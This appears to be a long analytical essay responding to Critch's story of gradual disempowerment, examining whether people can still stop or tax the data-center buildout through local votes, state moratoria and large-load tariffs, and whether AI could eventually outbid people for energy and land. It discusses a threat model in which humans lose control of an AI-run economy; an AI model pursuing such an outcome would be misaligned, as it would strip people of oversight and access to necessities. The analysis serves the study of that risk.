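A company can raise its share price and still harm its shareholders. *How exactly does the terminal goal of benefiting shareholders disappear[…]*, a reply to Christiano beneath Critch's story, gives three examples: a company may poison the place where its shareholders live, lock in and then exploit customers, some of whom are also shareholders, or destroy a rival whose shares the same people own.

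The third example applies to anyone who owns a broad fund. Suppose a saver has $1,000 in an AI company and $1,000 in a software company. If the AI company takes the software company's customers, its shares may rise by 10% while the software company's fall by 20%. The AI company's managers have done well by their own measure, but the saver has lost $100. The change could still be good overall, since customers may have gained from cheaper software, but the rise in the AI company's share price wouldn't prove that.

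The commenter's point weakens Christiano's argument but doesn't defeat it. Christiano was describing companies that serve their owners' real interests, and many companies today pursue something narrower. If people give automated managers the same narrow goal, those managers could do what the board told them and still harm the company's shareholders. But governments already deal with this problem through pollution rules, consumer protection and competition law, and Critch's ending also requires those protections to fail.

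Owners' ability to take money out of a company is a better sign that they benefit. Alphabet and Meta began paying dividends in 2024, and Microsoft has paid them for decades. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic plans to pay none. This is normal for a fast-growing company, but it means shareholders can get cash only by selling to other investors.

### Concentrated power

Some critics think the main danger is that a few people have too much power over AI, whether or not machines ever escape human control. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that disputes over individual sites distract from this danger. They note that companies spend about twice as much on business software as American companies are spending on data centers this year, and that AI companies want to capture the value of whole industries, including law, teaching and medicine. They recommend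 taxing AI computing and developing publicly controlled AI.

The AI Now Institute similarly argues that whether ChatGPT is useful matters less than whether the power of OpenAI and its partners is good for society. It also said in 2025 that AI had no profitable uses and none on the horizon. Anthropic's operating profit of almost $1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 contradicts that claim, though the company returned to a loss in the next quarter. The argument about power doesn't depend on the claim, because a company that makes large profits may have more political influence than one that loses money.

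Ownership and supply are concentrated. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, sell it computing, compete with it and resell Claude to their own customers. Anthropic says that control and capital need to be in fewer hands to reduce the risks of AI. It may be sincere, but the claim also serves the interests of the people who would hold that control and capital.

The leading AI companies can't count on keeping their customers, however. Anthropic's revenue rose from about a tenth of OpenAI's in 2024 to 1.7 times OpenAI's in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI has cut prices to win customers back. Schneier and Sanders themselves think smaller models that run on people's own devices could reduce the demand for data centers. The cloud companies and chipmakers are in a stronger position because they get paid whichever AI company wins.

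If a few people use AI to enrich themselves at everyone else's expense, people are still in control, and the remedies include taxes, competition law and limits on political spending. In Critch's story, no one is in control, because many boards can't agree to slow down. Concentration could make such an agreement easier, since a few founders can negotiate more easily than thousands of companies. But those founders would then decide the terms, and other people would have little say.

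## Testing whether people can still stop or redirect the buildout

People who own no shares in these companies can still refuse them land, permits and grid connections. In Critch's story, such refusals no longer work by the time people want to make them. In the United States in 2026, they often worked, though mainly against data centers not yet built.

### Local refusals and canceled projects

A developer usually needs a town or county to rezone land or grant a permit before it can build. Opponents fill the hearings, collect signatures and sometimes sue. The number of active opposition groups grew from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 in early 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

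Counts of the projects that opponents have stopped vary widely, mostly because some include delays. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) covers projects that opponents blocked or delayed, and Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) gives the same tracker's figures for the next quarter. The climate company Relae, formerly Carbon Direct, counts projects that stopped because of community opposition, according to *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) values that quarter's halted projects at $64 billion. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts only cancellations that followed sustained opposition.

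| Source | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March | Blocked or delayed | at least 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch, via Tom's Hardware | April–June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae, via Johnson; value from McLaren | July–September | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap | July–September | Canceled | | $130 billion |
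| Heatmap | January–September | Canceled | | at least $260 billion |

Relae's count of 16, the most cautious, is more than double the seven projects that stopped in the same quarter of 2025. Heatmap's value for those months is twice as high, and Heatmap thinks its total is too low because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. Each tracker also has to judge why developers withdrew. Some may have been unable to find a tenant or enough power, so opponents may get credit for some cancellations they didn't cause.

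Heatmap found that about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were canceled, which suggests that a determined town has a good chance of stopping a project. Heatmap's $260 billion figure is less useful. It should not be subtracted from the $720–740 billion that the four main hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026, because a project's value covers several years of spending and some of these projects might have failed anyway.

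The effect on the whole buildout looks much smaller. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that American communities have enacted more than 300 local bans, but that only three developments, totaling 2.3 GW, have faced delays as a result. Companies still expect to open 38 GW by 2027. The 2.3 GW probably covers only projects that the bans delayed. Bans mostly apply to future applications, and many cancellations happen because a developer withdraws a proposal.

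### The pauses in New York and Texas

In July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state to halt construction of large new data centers. For a year, the state's environmental department will issue no discretionary permits for data centers of 50 MW or more, unless it had already judged the application complete (Reuters, *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium*, 2026). The moratorium will end once officials finish writing environmental standards for new sites. The legislature had passed a stricter bill, with a 20 MW threshold, but hadn't sent it to her. Maine's governor had vetoed a similar freeze in April.

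New York's order affects real plans, since very large electricity users had asked to connect more than 12 GW to the state's grid by May, though some of those requests are probably speculative, as in Texas. Coen (2026) reports in *New York Enacting Nation's First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* that Hochul had already told regulators to make data centers pay more for their energy or supply their own. The moratorium gives officials time to write the rules before more companies start building.

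Texas paused two steps in connecting data centers to its main grid. On August 3, after connection requests had reached an estimated 474 GW, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers that wanted to join the grid (Walton 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). The audit covers up to 300 projects (Cobler 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). ERCOT, the grid operator, suspended its first group study on the day of the order. It also stopped approving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more to switch on, National Law Review reports.

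Companies could still build data centers during this pause. Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) reports that Abbott exempted data centers under construction that already had approval to connect, sites that generate their own power, and parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid. In September he added the second pause and told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers (DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*). The agency was issuing permits again by November 16, before ERCOT had finished the audit. As of November 28, National Law Review had found no public sign that the grid pause had ended.

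The Texas pause is stronger evidence than New York's that people can still control the buildout, because Texas has many more projects waiting and has long welcomed the industry. A letter from the governor was enough to stop grid approvals within a day. But stopping approvals for a few months is easier than changing the projects, and ERCOT's findings weren't due until December 10.

### Taxes and connection limits

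Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, has chosen to tax the electricity they use. A tax leaves companies free to build but gives the public a share of the proceeds. Whether it also discourages building depends on the rate. Suppose a 100 MW data center costs $4 billion and runs at full power all year. A tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour would cost its owner about $8.8 million a year, or 0.2% of the $4 billion. That would help a state budget, but few developers would abandon a project over it.

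Ireland has controlled grid connections for longer. In 2021 its energy regulator told grid companies to consider whether each new data center would strain the system, and the companies largely stopped offering connections around Dublin. Data centers' share of the country's metered electricity still rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, because sites that already had connections kept adding servers. Terms the regulator set in December 2025 require new data centers to provide generation or batteries that match their demand, and eventually to get at least 80% of their yearly electricity from new renewable sources in Ireland.

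The Irish case shows that consumption can rise even when a government blocks new connections for years. It also shows that a government can use its control over the grid to make companies supply their own power, which would do more for other customers than a temporary freeze.

### How a large-load tariff works

A large-load tariff is a set of standard terms for very large electricity users. It mainly protects other customers when a utility builds lines or power plants for a data center that closes early or never opens.

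Ohio's utility commission approved payment rules for large new data centers served by AEP Ohio, which covers the Columbus area, in July 2025. A new data center larger than 25 MW must pay for at least 85% of the electricity it signs up for each month, even if it uses less. This obligation lasts up to 12 years, including up to four years while the site grows to full size. The owner must also show that it can afford the payments, and must pay an exit fee if it cancels the project or can't meet its obligations.

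In the earlier example, a utility adds $300 million a year of fixed costs for a data center. If the data center closes and pays nothing, a household that uses 1,000 kWh a month pays $170, compared with $140 before the data center came. If a tariff instead makes the data center responsible for the whole $300 million, with a minimum payment of 85%, it owes $255 million a year even if it uses no electricity, and the household pays $144.50.

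If the owner wants to leave for good, the tariff might require an exit fee equal to three years of minimum payments, or $765 million. The household would have the same protection for those three years. After that, its bill would rise to $170 unless the utility found another customer for the equipment or the equipment's cost had fallen.

A tariff can also remove speculative requests from the queue, because a developer that isn't sure it will build won't want to commit to 12 years of payments. After AEP Ohio introduced its terms, its queue of data center projects shrank from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Screening projects this way costs less than building power lines and waiting to see which projects use them.

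The tariff terms don't stop a working data center from raising wholesale and capacity prices for everyone else. In Ohio and other states on the PJM grid, data centers probably add more to household bills through those prices than through unused power lines. A tariff therefore protects other customers well if the buildout collapses, but only to a limited extent while it continues.

In November the staff of Texas's utility commission proposed a standard contract under which a large electricity user would pay the full cost of its connection and a minimum bill based on its contracted peak demand. The contract would also let ERCOT give some of a user's transmission capacity to someone else in certain circumstances.

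### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

In March 2026 seven technology companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, an agreement with the White House. Tran (2026), in *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics*, lists the signatories as Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Oracle, OpenAI and Anthropic. Other accounts list xAI instead of Anthropic, which made a similar promise separately. The companies agreed to pay the full cost of the new power plants and transmission lines their data centers need, and to sign long-term energy contracts so that households don't have to pay if a project uses less power than planned.

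The pledge is not binding, so a household whose bill rises can't use it to sue anyone. State commissions, not the White House, set retail electricity rates, and they can enforce the promises by writing them into tariffs or contracts. S&P Global reports that a group of governors pledged in January to use their own powers to "allocate costs to data centers and protect residential customers."

A company that keeps its promise to pay for new power can still raise other people's electricity bills. If its data center opens in 2027 and the power plant it paid for opens in 2031, everyone on the grid competes for the existing supply in the meantime.

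A contract between one company and one utility can be stronger than the pledge, because a commission or court can enforce it. Meta has an agreement with Entergy Louisiana for 7 GW of power for its Hyperion campus. The utility claims Meta's payments will save other customers $20 billion over 20 years. Entergy gains from the deal, and its forecast depends on what it would have built without Meta.

### Polls and the November elections

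In a Gallup poll released in May 2026, 71% of Americans said they would oppose a data center in their area. An August survey by Heatmap put opposition at 75%, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Six in ten adults in a Pew Research Center survey said they would not be comfortable with a new data center nearby.

People can object to a data center next door and still want the service it provides, as many do with airports. In response to a broader question in a Reuters/Ipsos poll, only one in three Americans approved of the fast pace of construction. This is better evidence of doubt about the buildout itself, but people who dislike the pace may not want to stop construction.

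On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and 40 of the results favored new limits or requirements (The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*). Other trackers' totals range from nearly 40 to 46. The only result favoring the industry was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a requirement to hold public hearings before the town approves large industrial projects (Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*).

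Most of the measures were less drastic than a ban. Many apply only to sites above a threshold, typically 25 MW, and some last only 180 days. But residents of Urbana and Hubbard in Ohio approved outright bans with 76% and 77% of the vote. In Kansas, one community passed a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it. A developer could probably avoid that ban with a closed-loop cooling system, which would at least protect the community's water.

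These 41 contests weren't a random sample of American towns. Citizens rather than elected officials started more than half of them, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), so opponents had already organized in many of the places that voted. National polls suggest that similar measures would be popular elsewhere.

Capital B also reports an estimate by the group Data Center Resistance that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group opposes data centers, so its figure needs an independent check. If it is even roughly right, the companies gained very little from their spending.

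Races for higher office are harder to interpret. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa, who has called for an immediate moratorium on data centers, defeated Abbott in Texas. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after his campaign called his opponent "the face of data centers." An NBC exit poll found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

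Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University, warned against linking the results too directly to data centers. Abbott's defeat supports his warning, because Abbott had himself paused grid approvals.

Voters have also removed officials over decisions that affect data centers. Tran reports that in 2024 voters in Warrenton, Virginia, replaced the whole town council after it approved an Amazon project. In 2025 Democrats won two seats on Georgia's utility commission by more than 25 points, after a campaign largely about rising bills. The Georgia elections may matter more for households, since the commission sets their rates.

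### Secrecy, lawsuits and federal support

People can't refuse a project they don't know about. Many technology companies ask local officials and utilities to sign confidentiality agreements that hide a project's water use, power demand and location until the deal is nearly complete. In Hermantown, Minnesota, officials discussed a Microsoft data center for over a year before residents learned about it from public records. Tom's Hardware describes another project that used 29 million gallons of water over 15 months before neighbors noticed low water pressure and discovered why.

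Secrecy may also provoke the resistance that companies want to avoid. Carbon Direct concluded that the fastest and most lasting opposition came more from objections to how developers and officials made decisions than from worries about resources alone. Carbon Direct sells advice to developers, so it has some reason to stress a problem that better consultation could fix. It also found that nearly two-thirds of the blocked investment was in counties that voted for Donald Trump in 2024.

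A town that rejects a project may still be unable to stop it. Fortune (2026) reports that Saline, Michigan, rejected a $16 billion data center, but construction began weeks later. The developer had sued, and the local government settled. A small town can rarely afford a long case against a company whose budget is thousands of times larger. State laws also often exempt already approved projects from new local limits, so voters may have power over only the next proposal.

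The federal government has mostly taken the companies' side. A 2025 executive order directed agencies to speed up permits for data centers, including on federal land, where local zoning generally doesn't apply. In October 2025 the energy secretary asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to take charge of connecting large users to the high-voltage grid, which states have mostly overseen. Trump has said communities that reject data centers will become "backwards and poor."

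But federal efforts to override the states have had limits. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and told his advisers to draft a federal law to override them. He said the draft should not override state rules on data center infrastructure, except through general permitting reforms. New York and Texas acted after that order. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a nationwide pause on construction, but Congress hasn't passed it.

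Industry money also goes into elections. Tran reports that Leading the Future, a political fund that supports rapid AI development, had raised $125 million by April 2026. Elon Musk, who owns data centers through SpaceX, spent $474 million in the midterms, though his money went to Republicans and conservative groups generally, as well as to candidates who favor AI. Spending on this scale could win the industry more supporters in Congress than it won in the towns, especially if candidates campaign on other issues.

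### Projects that move to the next state

Digital Realty, which operates data centers, told Reuters that New York's moratorium would probably push investment to other states. Jay Neveloff, a real estate lawyer, went further, telling Coen that "this market simply cannot be stopped" and that any state that tries will fall behind. Both have a business interest in construction, but the company's claim has a precedent. Singapore stopped approving new data centers from 2019 to 2022, and much of the investment went across the border to Johor in Malaysia.

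A town that turns away a data center keeps its water and avoids the noise and local air pollution. But its residents' electricity bills may still rise if the data center is built elsewhere on the same grid, as households in New Jersey have found with projects in Virginia.

This resembles the version of Critch's story in which countries relax their rules to attract companies. Each state may want tighter rules but fear that it will lose jobs and tax revenue if it acts first. If the fear were strong enough, every state would keep its rules loose even though most of its voters wanted tighter ones.

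So far, states have moved in the opposite direction. According to Tom's Hardware, 30 have adopted rules on where data centers can be built or what resources they can use. Tran describes governors in Pennsylvania, Illinois and Maryland who once courted the industry and now want to cut its tax breaks or set conditions. Each new set of rules leaves fewer places for a rejected project to go, so the next state takes less risk by acting. Companies could still build abroad, but they would face grid limits there too, and some customers need their data nearby.

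The evidence that people can still stop the buildout is stronger locally than nationally. People have stopped many individual projects, but Congress hasn't passed the proposed nationwide pause, and the Trump administration wants construction to continue. Elected officials made that choice, and a later government could reverse it. Critch's view would have stronger support if Congress passed a limit and companies built anyway.

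### How long the leverage could last

Data centers still need land, cooling, power and permission, so someone can refuse them at several points. This is the best reason to think citizens will keep their leverage, but most of those points come before a site opens. Once a data center has its permits, a town can usually do little more than enforce them. New limits can even help the owners of existing sites by reducing competition, which lets them charge higher rents.

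Companies can also try to reduce what they need from the public, such as a grid connection. *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (Mondaq, 2026) suggested that developers in a hurry consider ways to start operating without ERCOT's connection process. A site with its own gas plant can avoid the queue, but it still needs fuel and an air permit. The permit requirement limits a company only if it is enforced. Tom's Hardware reports that the Colossus 2 data center ran on 59 gas turbines that had no permits.

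People may have the legal power to refuse data centers but feel unable to use that power because they depend on the money. Loudoun County, Virginia, is a useful test because data centers provide a large part of its budget. DCD reports that in September 2026 the county's board voted to pause new applications anyway. The pause didn't threaten the taxes from existing sites, but closing one of those sites would force the county to raise other taxes or cut services.

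At the national level, the economy depends on construction itself. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, acknowledged that a slowdown in AI investment could risk a recession, although a complete halt would probably take only about 1 percentage point off growth. A government could legally refuse new sites far more easily than close existing ones. A gradual limit would do less harm than a sudden halt, and is easier to introduce before whole regions depend on the work.

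Dependence on the services could last longer. If hospitals, banks and power companies come to rely on AI, switching off its data centers would harm the people the government wanted to protect. But people already depend on electricity and telephone networks, and governments still control prices, inspect the networks and order changes. Regulators could do the same with data centers as long as they can find out what the companies are doing and make the companies obey. In Critch's story, regulators lose the records they need. So the disclosures Texas demanded about ownership, energy and water could matter more in the long run than the pause.

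Owners have to replace AI servers about every six years, which gives governments another chance to intervene. A state that wanted to shrink the industry slowly could tax the replacements without closing any data centers. Many states now do the opposite by exempting servers from sales tax.

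## Judging whether AI could later outbid people for energy and land

Data centers used about 1.7% of the world's electricity in 2025. That is weak evidence about their share in 2050, because their use is growing quickly and AI could become far more valuable. Noah Smith has made the most detailed argument that AI could eventually price people out of energy, although he is fairly optimistic about AI and jobs.

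### Why people might keep their jobs

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, first published in March 2024, Smith assumes that AI will eventually do every job better than people can, but argues that people might still have well-paid work. His reason is comparative advantage, the principle that everyone should do the work for which they give up the least. He borrows a textbook example in which a venture capitalist types faster than any secretary but still hires one, because each hour spent typing is an hour not spent making deals.

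Computing is the limited resource for AI. Suppose a certain amount of computing can produce $1,000 of value by seeing a patient for an hour or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering, while a human doctor produces $200 by seeing the patient. Using the AI to see the patient would gain its owner $1,000 but give up $2,000 of engineering. If the doctor sees the patient instead, the AI can do the engineering and together they produce $2,200, so the doctor gets the work even though the AI is five times better at it.

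Some readers replied that computing will become too cheap for this to matter. Smith answers that a richer society will keep finding more valuable uses for AI, so using it for anything but its best work will always mean giving up something of value. That is plausible as long as the amount of computing is finite. But even if Smith is right, the doctor may not be able to live on what patients will pay, because that also depends on the prices of food, housing and power.

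### The horse comparison

Comparative advantage protects people only if the amount of AI is limited by something people don't need. Computing power is such a limit, because human brains don't run on chips. But people do need energy, so if AI's owners can always turn more of it into more AI, they may bid up its price until many people can't afford electricity, manufactured goods or even food.

Smith compares this to what happened to horses. They still had a comparative advantage in pulling things after motor vehicles arrived, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. It fell even though feed was getting cheaper, because there were more profitable uses for the city land that stables took up and the time people spent on horses. A horse that could still do useful work could therefore be worth less than it cost to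 keep.

Unlike horses, people own property and can vote. Smith expects most governments to step in before AI makes people starve. He also thinks energy might never become the main limit on AI, because chips are so hard to make. He cites Rock's Law, an observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices haven't risen like that, so other bottlenecks must explain the cost. But Rock's Law is poor evidence that chipmaking will keep AI scarce, because computing became vastly cheaper over the decades as factories became more expensive.

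### Newman's objections

The software entrepreneur Steve Newman points out in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, a reply to Smith, that workers use valuable materials and equipment, and that an AI may get better results from them. Suppose an engine repair uses $1,000 of parts. If a human mechanic ruins the parts in 10% of repairs and an AI in 1%, the human wastes $90 more per repair on average. A garage would hire the human only if the human charged at least $90 less than the AI. If the AI charged $80, the human couldn't get the job even by working for free.

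Newman adds that explaining a job to a person may take longer than having an AI do it, and that jobs may change faster than people can retrain. A reader replied that AI would be too expensive for ordinary jobs because its owners could earn much more by using it for research. That might save the mechanic's job, since a garage could find it cheaper to accept the wasted parts than to pay $500 for the AI. Whether people keep such jobs therefore depends on how scarce computing remains.

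In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, Newman published the emails he and Smith then exchanged. Newman asked why an economy geared only towards growth would devote land, materials and electricity to people when it could use them to build more chip factories. Smith replied that this depends on how far technology can make energy the only limit on computing. They agreed that people would be fine if a natural limit held AI back, if governments imposed one, or if governments shared the wealth. Otherwise, many people could become destitute once AI had replaced every human skill. Newman doubts that a natural limit will appear, and he is right that without one, people would have to rely on politics rather than on comparative advantage.

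### What Restrepo's model implies for wages

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, builds a mathematical model of an economy in which AI can do all valuable work and the supply of computing keeps growing. No employer in the model pays a person more than it would cost to replace them with computing. If the computing needed to do a nurse's work costs $30,000 a year, a nurse can't earn more than $30,000, however rich the economy becomes. Total income grows with computing while wages level off, so workers' share of income falls toward zero.

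Total wages are still no lower than they were before AI. To prove this, Restrepo imagines that a representative 1% of workers move to a zone without AI and work as before. They would produce as much as they did before AI. If that were more than they add to the AI economy, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so the move can't raise output, and total wages must be at least as high as before. Some workers can still lose, especially those who were well paid because their skills were rare.

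But the people in the zone would need land and energy. Restrepo acknowledges that his proof fails if these are scarce, because the zone would have to compete with AI for them. He replies that AI would help expand the supply. Even if it didn't, he argues, the total of wages and income from land would still rise, and people own the land.

That second reply holds for people as a group, but a family that rents its home would pay the higher rents without receiving any of them. In this model, outbidding moves income from people without property to people with it. Outbidding becomes a loss for people as a group only if they no longer own the land, or if the companies that own it no longer serve them.

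### Absolute disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "absolute disempowerment" for an economy that looks rich but in which people struggle to meet even basic needs. In relative disempowerment, by contrast, people live comfortably but control a shrinking share of the economy. The paper describes two main ways people could lose access to necessities.

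The outbidding that Smith fears could extend to land and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues add that some goods might still be abundant, so people could have unlimited entertainment but be unable to afford food. Companies might also stop maintaining the factories and supply chains that people depend on, because AI customers are more profitable.

A fall in people's share of spending is not enough to support the supply-chain argument. American consumers account for about 70% of spending in the economy. If that share fell to 7% while the economy grew tenfold, they would still spend as much as before. A bakery can stay open while a chip factory earns more, as long as the bakery's customers can pay for the flour, power and labor. It closes if their incomes fall or if AI bids up its costs, and the second case is another form of outbidding.

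Services with high fixed costs are an exception. If data centers left a power grid to generate their own electricity, households would have to pay a larger share of the cost of its lines, even if power were plentiful.

### How much a data center could pay for power

Epoch AI estimates that a data center with 1 GW of computing equipment costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run. That includes the yearly cost of its chips and buildings, with a return for investors. Epoch AI assumes that the equipment runs at 71% of capacity on average, that cooling and other systems add 14% to its electricity use, and that power costs 8.34 cents per kWh.

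The site therefore uses 1 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.71 × 1.14, or about 7.1 TWh a year. This electricity costs about $590 million, or 7% of the yearly total. If the chips lasted three years, the total would rise to about $13 billion and electricity's share would fall to under 5%, while a seven-year life would lower the total to $7 billion and raise the share to about 8%.

Suppose the price of electricity rises by the same number of cents per kWh for the data center and for a household that uses 1,000 kWh a month. Before the increase, the household pays $160 a month, or $1,920 a year.

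| Price the data center pays per kWh | Data center's yearly cost | Household's yearly electricity bill |
|---|---|---|
| 8.34 cents | $8.5 billion | $1,920 |
| Twice as much | $9.1 billion (7% more) | $2,920 (52% more) |
| Five times as much | $10.9 billion (28% more) | $5,920 (208% more) |
| Ten times as much | $13.8 billion (63% more) | $10,930 (469% more) |

At five times today's price, a household with an income of $30,000 would spend a fifth of it on electricity. Households that use less electricity would spend less. The IEA equates a 100 MW data center with 100,000 households, or about 8.8 MWh a year each, which is roughly a quarter less than the household in the table uses.

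How much the owner would pay for electricity depends on what the computing earns. If it brought in $10 billion a year, the owner could spend another $1.5 billion on electricity before the site stopped being worth building. The owner could then pay about 30 cents per kWh, 3.5 times the starting price. A price that high would raise the household's bill to about $4,460. If competition between AI companies held revenue to $8.5 billion, even a small increase in the electricity price would make a new site unprofitable.

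Once the site exists, its owner can't get back the money spent on chips. Suppose the site earns $8.5 billion a year and pays $500 million for staff, maintenance and other running costs. The owner would have reason to keep it running until electricity cost $8 billion a year, or about $1.13 per kWh. During a shortage, existing data centers could therefore outbid almost anyone.

Factories would probably stop buying before most households did. An aluminum smelter needs about 14,000 kWh per ton of metal, so doubling the price of electricity would add almost $1,200 to the cost of each ton. People might then notice the effect first in the price of goods. This shows only that the price alone might not stop AI companies from using electricity, not that electricity will become so expensive.

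### Whether new power plants would hold down the price

The main reply to Smith is that high electricity prices encourage people to build power plants. Suppose a new plant can cover its costs, including a normal return for investors, at $80 per MWh. If data centers bid the price up to $200, the plant earns $120 above its costs on each MWh. Other investors build plants to earn the same profit until the price falls to around $80. If sellers compete, AI companies pay around that price, even though they may be willing to pay far more.

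This means AI can outbid people for long only if supply can't grow or each new plant costs more than the last. Gas plants have become more expensive. If a plant costs $2,400 per kilowatt instead of $1,000, runs 60% of the time and has to earn back 10% of its cost each year, the increase adds about 2.7 cents to each kWh. That is $27 a month for a household that gets all its electricity from such plants. This would be a serious expense for many families, but it is far below the level at which they could no longer afford to live.

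There is good evidence that electricity supply can grow much faster than data centers' present demand. Infobae reports the IEA's forecast that world electricity consumption will rise by 2,100 TWh between 2025 and 2027. Data centers are expected to add only about a quarter as much over five years. The agency's head, Fatih Birol, expects the world to add about 12,000 GW of generating capacity in the next decade, compared with 5,000 GW in the last. Much of the new capacity will be solar, which produces far less electricity per gigawatt than a plant that runs around the clock.

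Plans for gas plants have grown too. As of August 2026, developers had proposed about 180 GW of gas plants for American data centers, almost the gas capacity of the entire European Union, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*. Many of these plants, like many proposed data centers, will never open. In April, the IEA expected only 15–27 GW of gas plants at data center sites worldwide to be supplying those sites by 2030.

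Investors don't seem to expect lasting scarcity either. The IEA found that AI had not generally raised energy companies' share prices since ChatGPT's release, although makers of turbines and electrical equipment had benefited. If investors expected AI to make all energy expensive for decades, energy producers' shares should have risen too. But investors can misjudge new technologies, and few plan 30 years ahead.

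New power plants can still open too late to help households that are already paying more. Infobae reports that over 2,500 GW of power plants, batteries and large users are waiting for grid connections. Governments can also make a temporary shortage last by refusing permits for plants and power lines. When a local government blocks a solar farm, for example, it makes outbidding more likely, whereas blocking a data center reduces demand for electricity.

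### Which resources can't grow

Land fits Smith's argument better than electricity does. Nobody can make more land in central London or more of the best farmland, so a higher price mainly changes who uses it. River water in a dry region is similar, though desalination can limit its price near the coast. Gas turbines, transformers and chips don't fit, because factories can make more of them. Natural gas is finite, but producers can drill more wells and power companies can switch to other sources.

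Building more power plants can also turn competition for energy into competition for land. Suppose 1 MW of solar panels covers 6 acres and produces 2,200 MWh a year. At $30 per MWh, an acre earns $11,000 a year from electricity, while an acre of corn might bring in $800 before costs. Even after paying for panels, the solar company can offer far more rent than a farmer can.

Even so, AI would have to expand enormously to threaten the food supply this way. The Berkeley laboratory expects American data centers to use 649 TWh in 2030. At the same yield, solar farms supplying all of that electricity would cover about 1.8 million acres, or 0.2% of the country's farmland. If AI used ten times as much electricity as the United States did in 2024, the solar farms would cover about an eighth of the farmland. Putting panels in deserts and on rooftops, or using nuclear plants, could reduce that share.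 City land could become a problem sooner, as it did for horses, because people need homes near their work.

### Projections to 2030 and beyond

Smith, Hubbard and colleagues at the Berkeley laboratory estimate in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) that data centers will use 11.8% of American electricity in 2030, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%, up from 4.7% in 2024. They start with expected shipments of chips and servers, then estimate each machine's power use. If customers keep the chips that run AI models busier than expected, and those chips also use more power when idle, the 2030 total rises from 649 to 782 TWh. If AI chips last four years instead of five, the total falls from 649 to 590 TWh.

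The range combines the highest and lowest assumptions about the equipment. It doesn't cover technological breakthroughs, sudden changes in the market or a shortage of grid power, so the real figure could easily fall outside it. The researchers' figures imply that data centers will account for only a third of the growth in American electricity use from 2024 to 2030. Other users, such as factories and electric cars, will also compete with households for new supply.

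EPRI tracks construction projects instead of chip shipments and forecasts a share of 9% to 17% in 2030. Its projections are about 60% higher than in 2024. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) notes that, in general, newer estimates are higher than older ones.

The IEA projected in 2025 that data centers worldwide would use about 945 TWh in 2030. It raised this to 950 TWh in April 2026, and to 1,000 TWh in November, according to Asianet Newsable. Growth from 485 TWh in 2025 to 945 TWh in 2030 would be a 1.95-fold increase, or about 14% a year.

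If that rate continued, data centers would use about 13,600 TWh in 2050, nearly half as much electricity as the whole world used in 2025. World electricity use may nearly double by 2050, according to Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report*, so data centers would use about a quarter of the total. By 2056 they would use more than the whole world did in 2025. By 2125 they would need about a fifth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

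Growth must therefore slow at some point, but we can't tell when from the calculation. American electricity use grew by about 8% a year from 1950 to 1973. At that rate, it would have grown more than 40-fold over the next 50 years, but it only a little more than doubled. Oil shocks, more efficient machines and the decline of heavy industry slowed the growth.

Forecasters can also miss an acceleration. In 2016, Berkeley Lab expected American data centers' electricity use to stay nearly flat until 2020. In 2024, it reported that their use had tripled in a decade and could double or triple again by 2028. Over 25 years, a small difference between how fast AI becomes more efficient and how fast its use grows could determine whether the industry ends up modest or enormous.

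The projections to 2030 help with planning power lines and power plants, but they can't settle Smith's argument, which is about a time when AI can do nearly all valuable work and its owners can pay far more for energy.

### Sharing the income from AI

In *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, Smith proposes two safeguards: sharing AI's income so that people can afford what they need, and reserving enough natural resources for them. Restrepo similarly suggests a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource and sharing the returns from it.

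In his emails to Newman, Smith also suggested that governments take ownership of natural resources and pay the proceeds to everyone. His model is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. If AI companies then bid more for those resources, everyone's income would rise.

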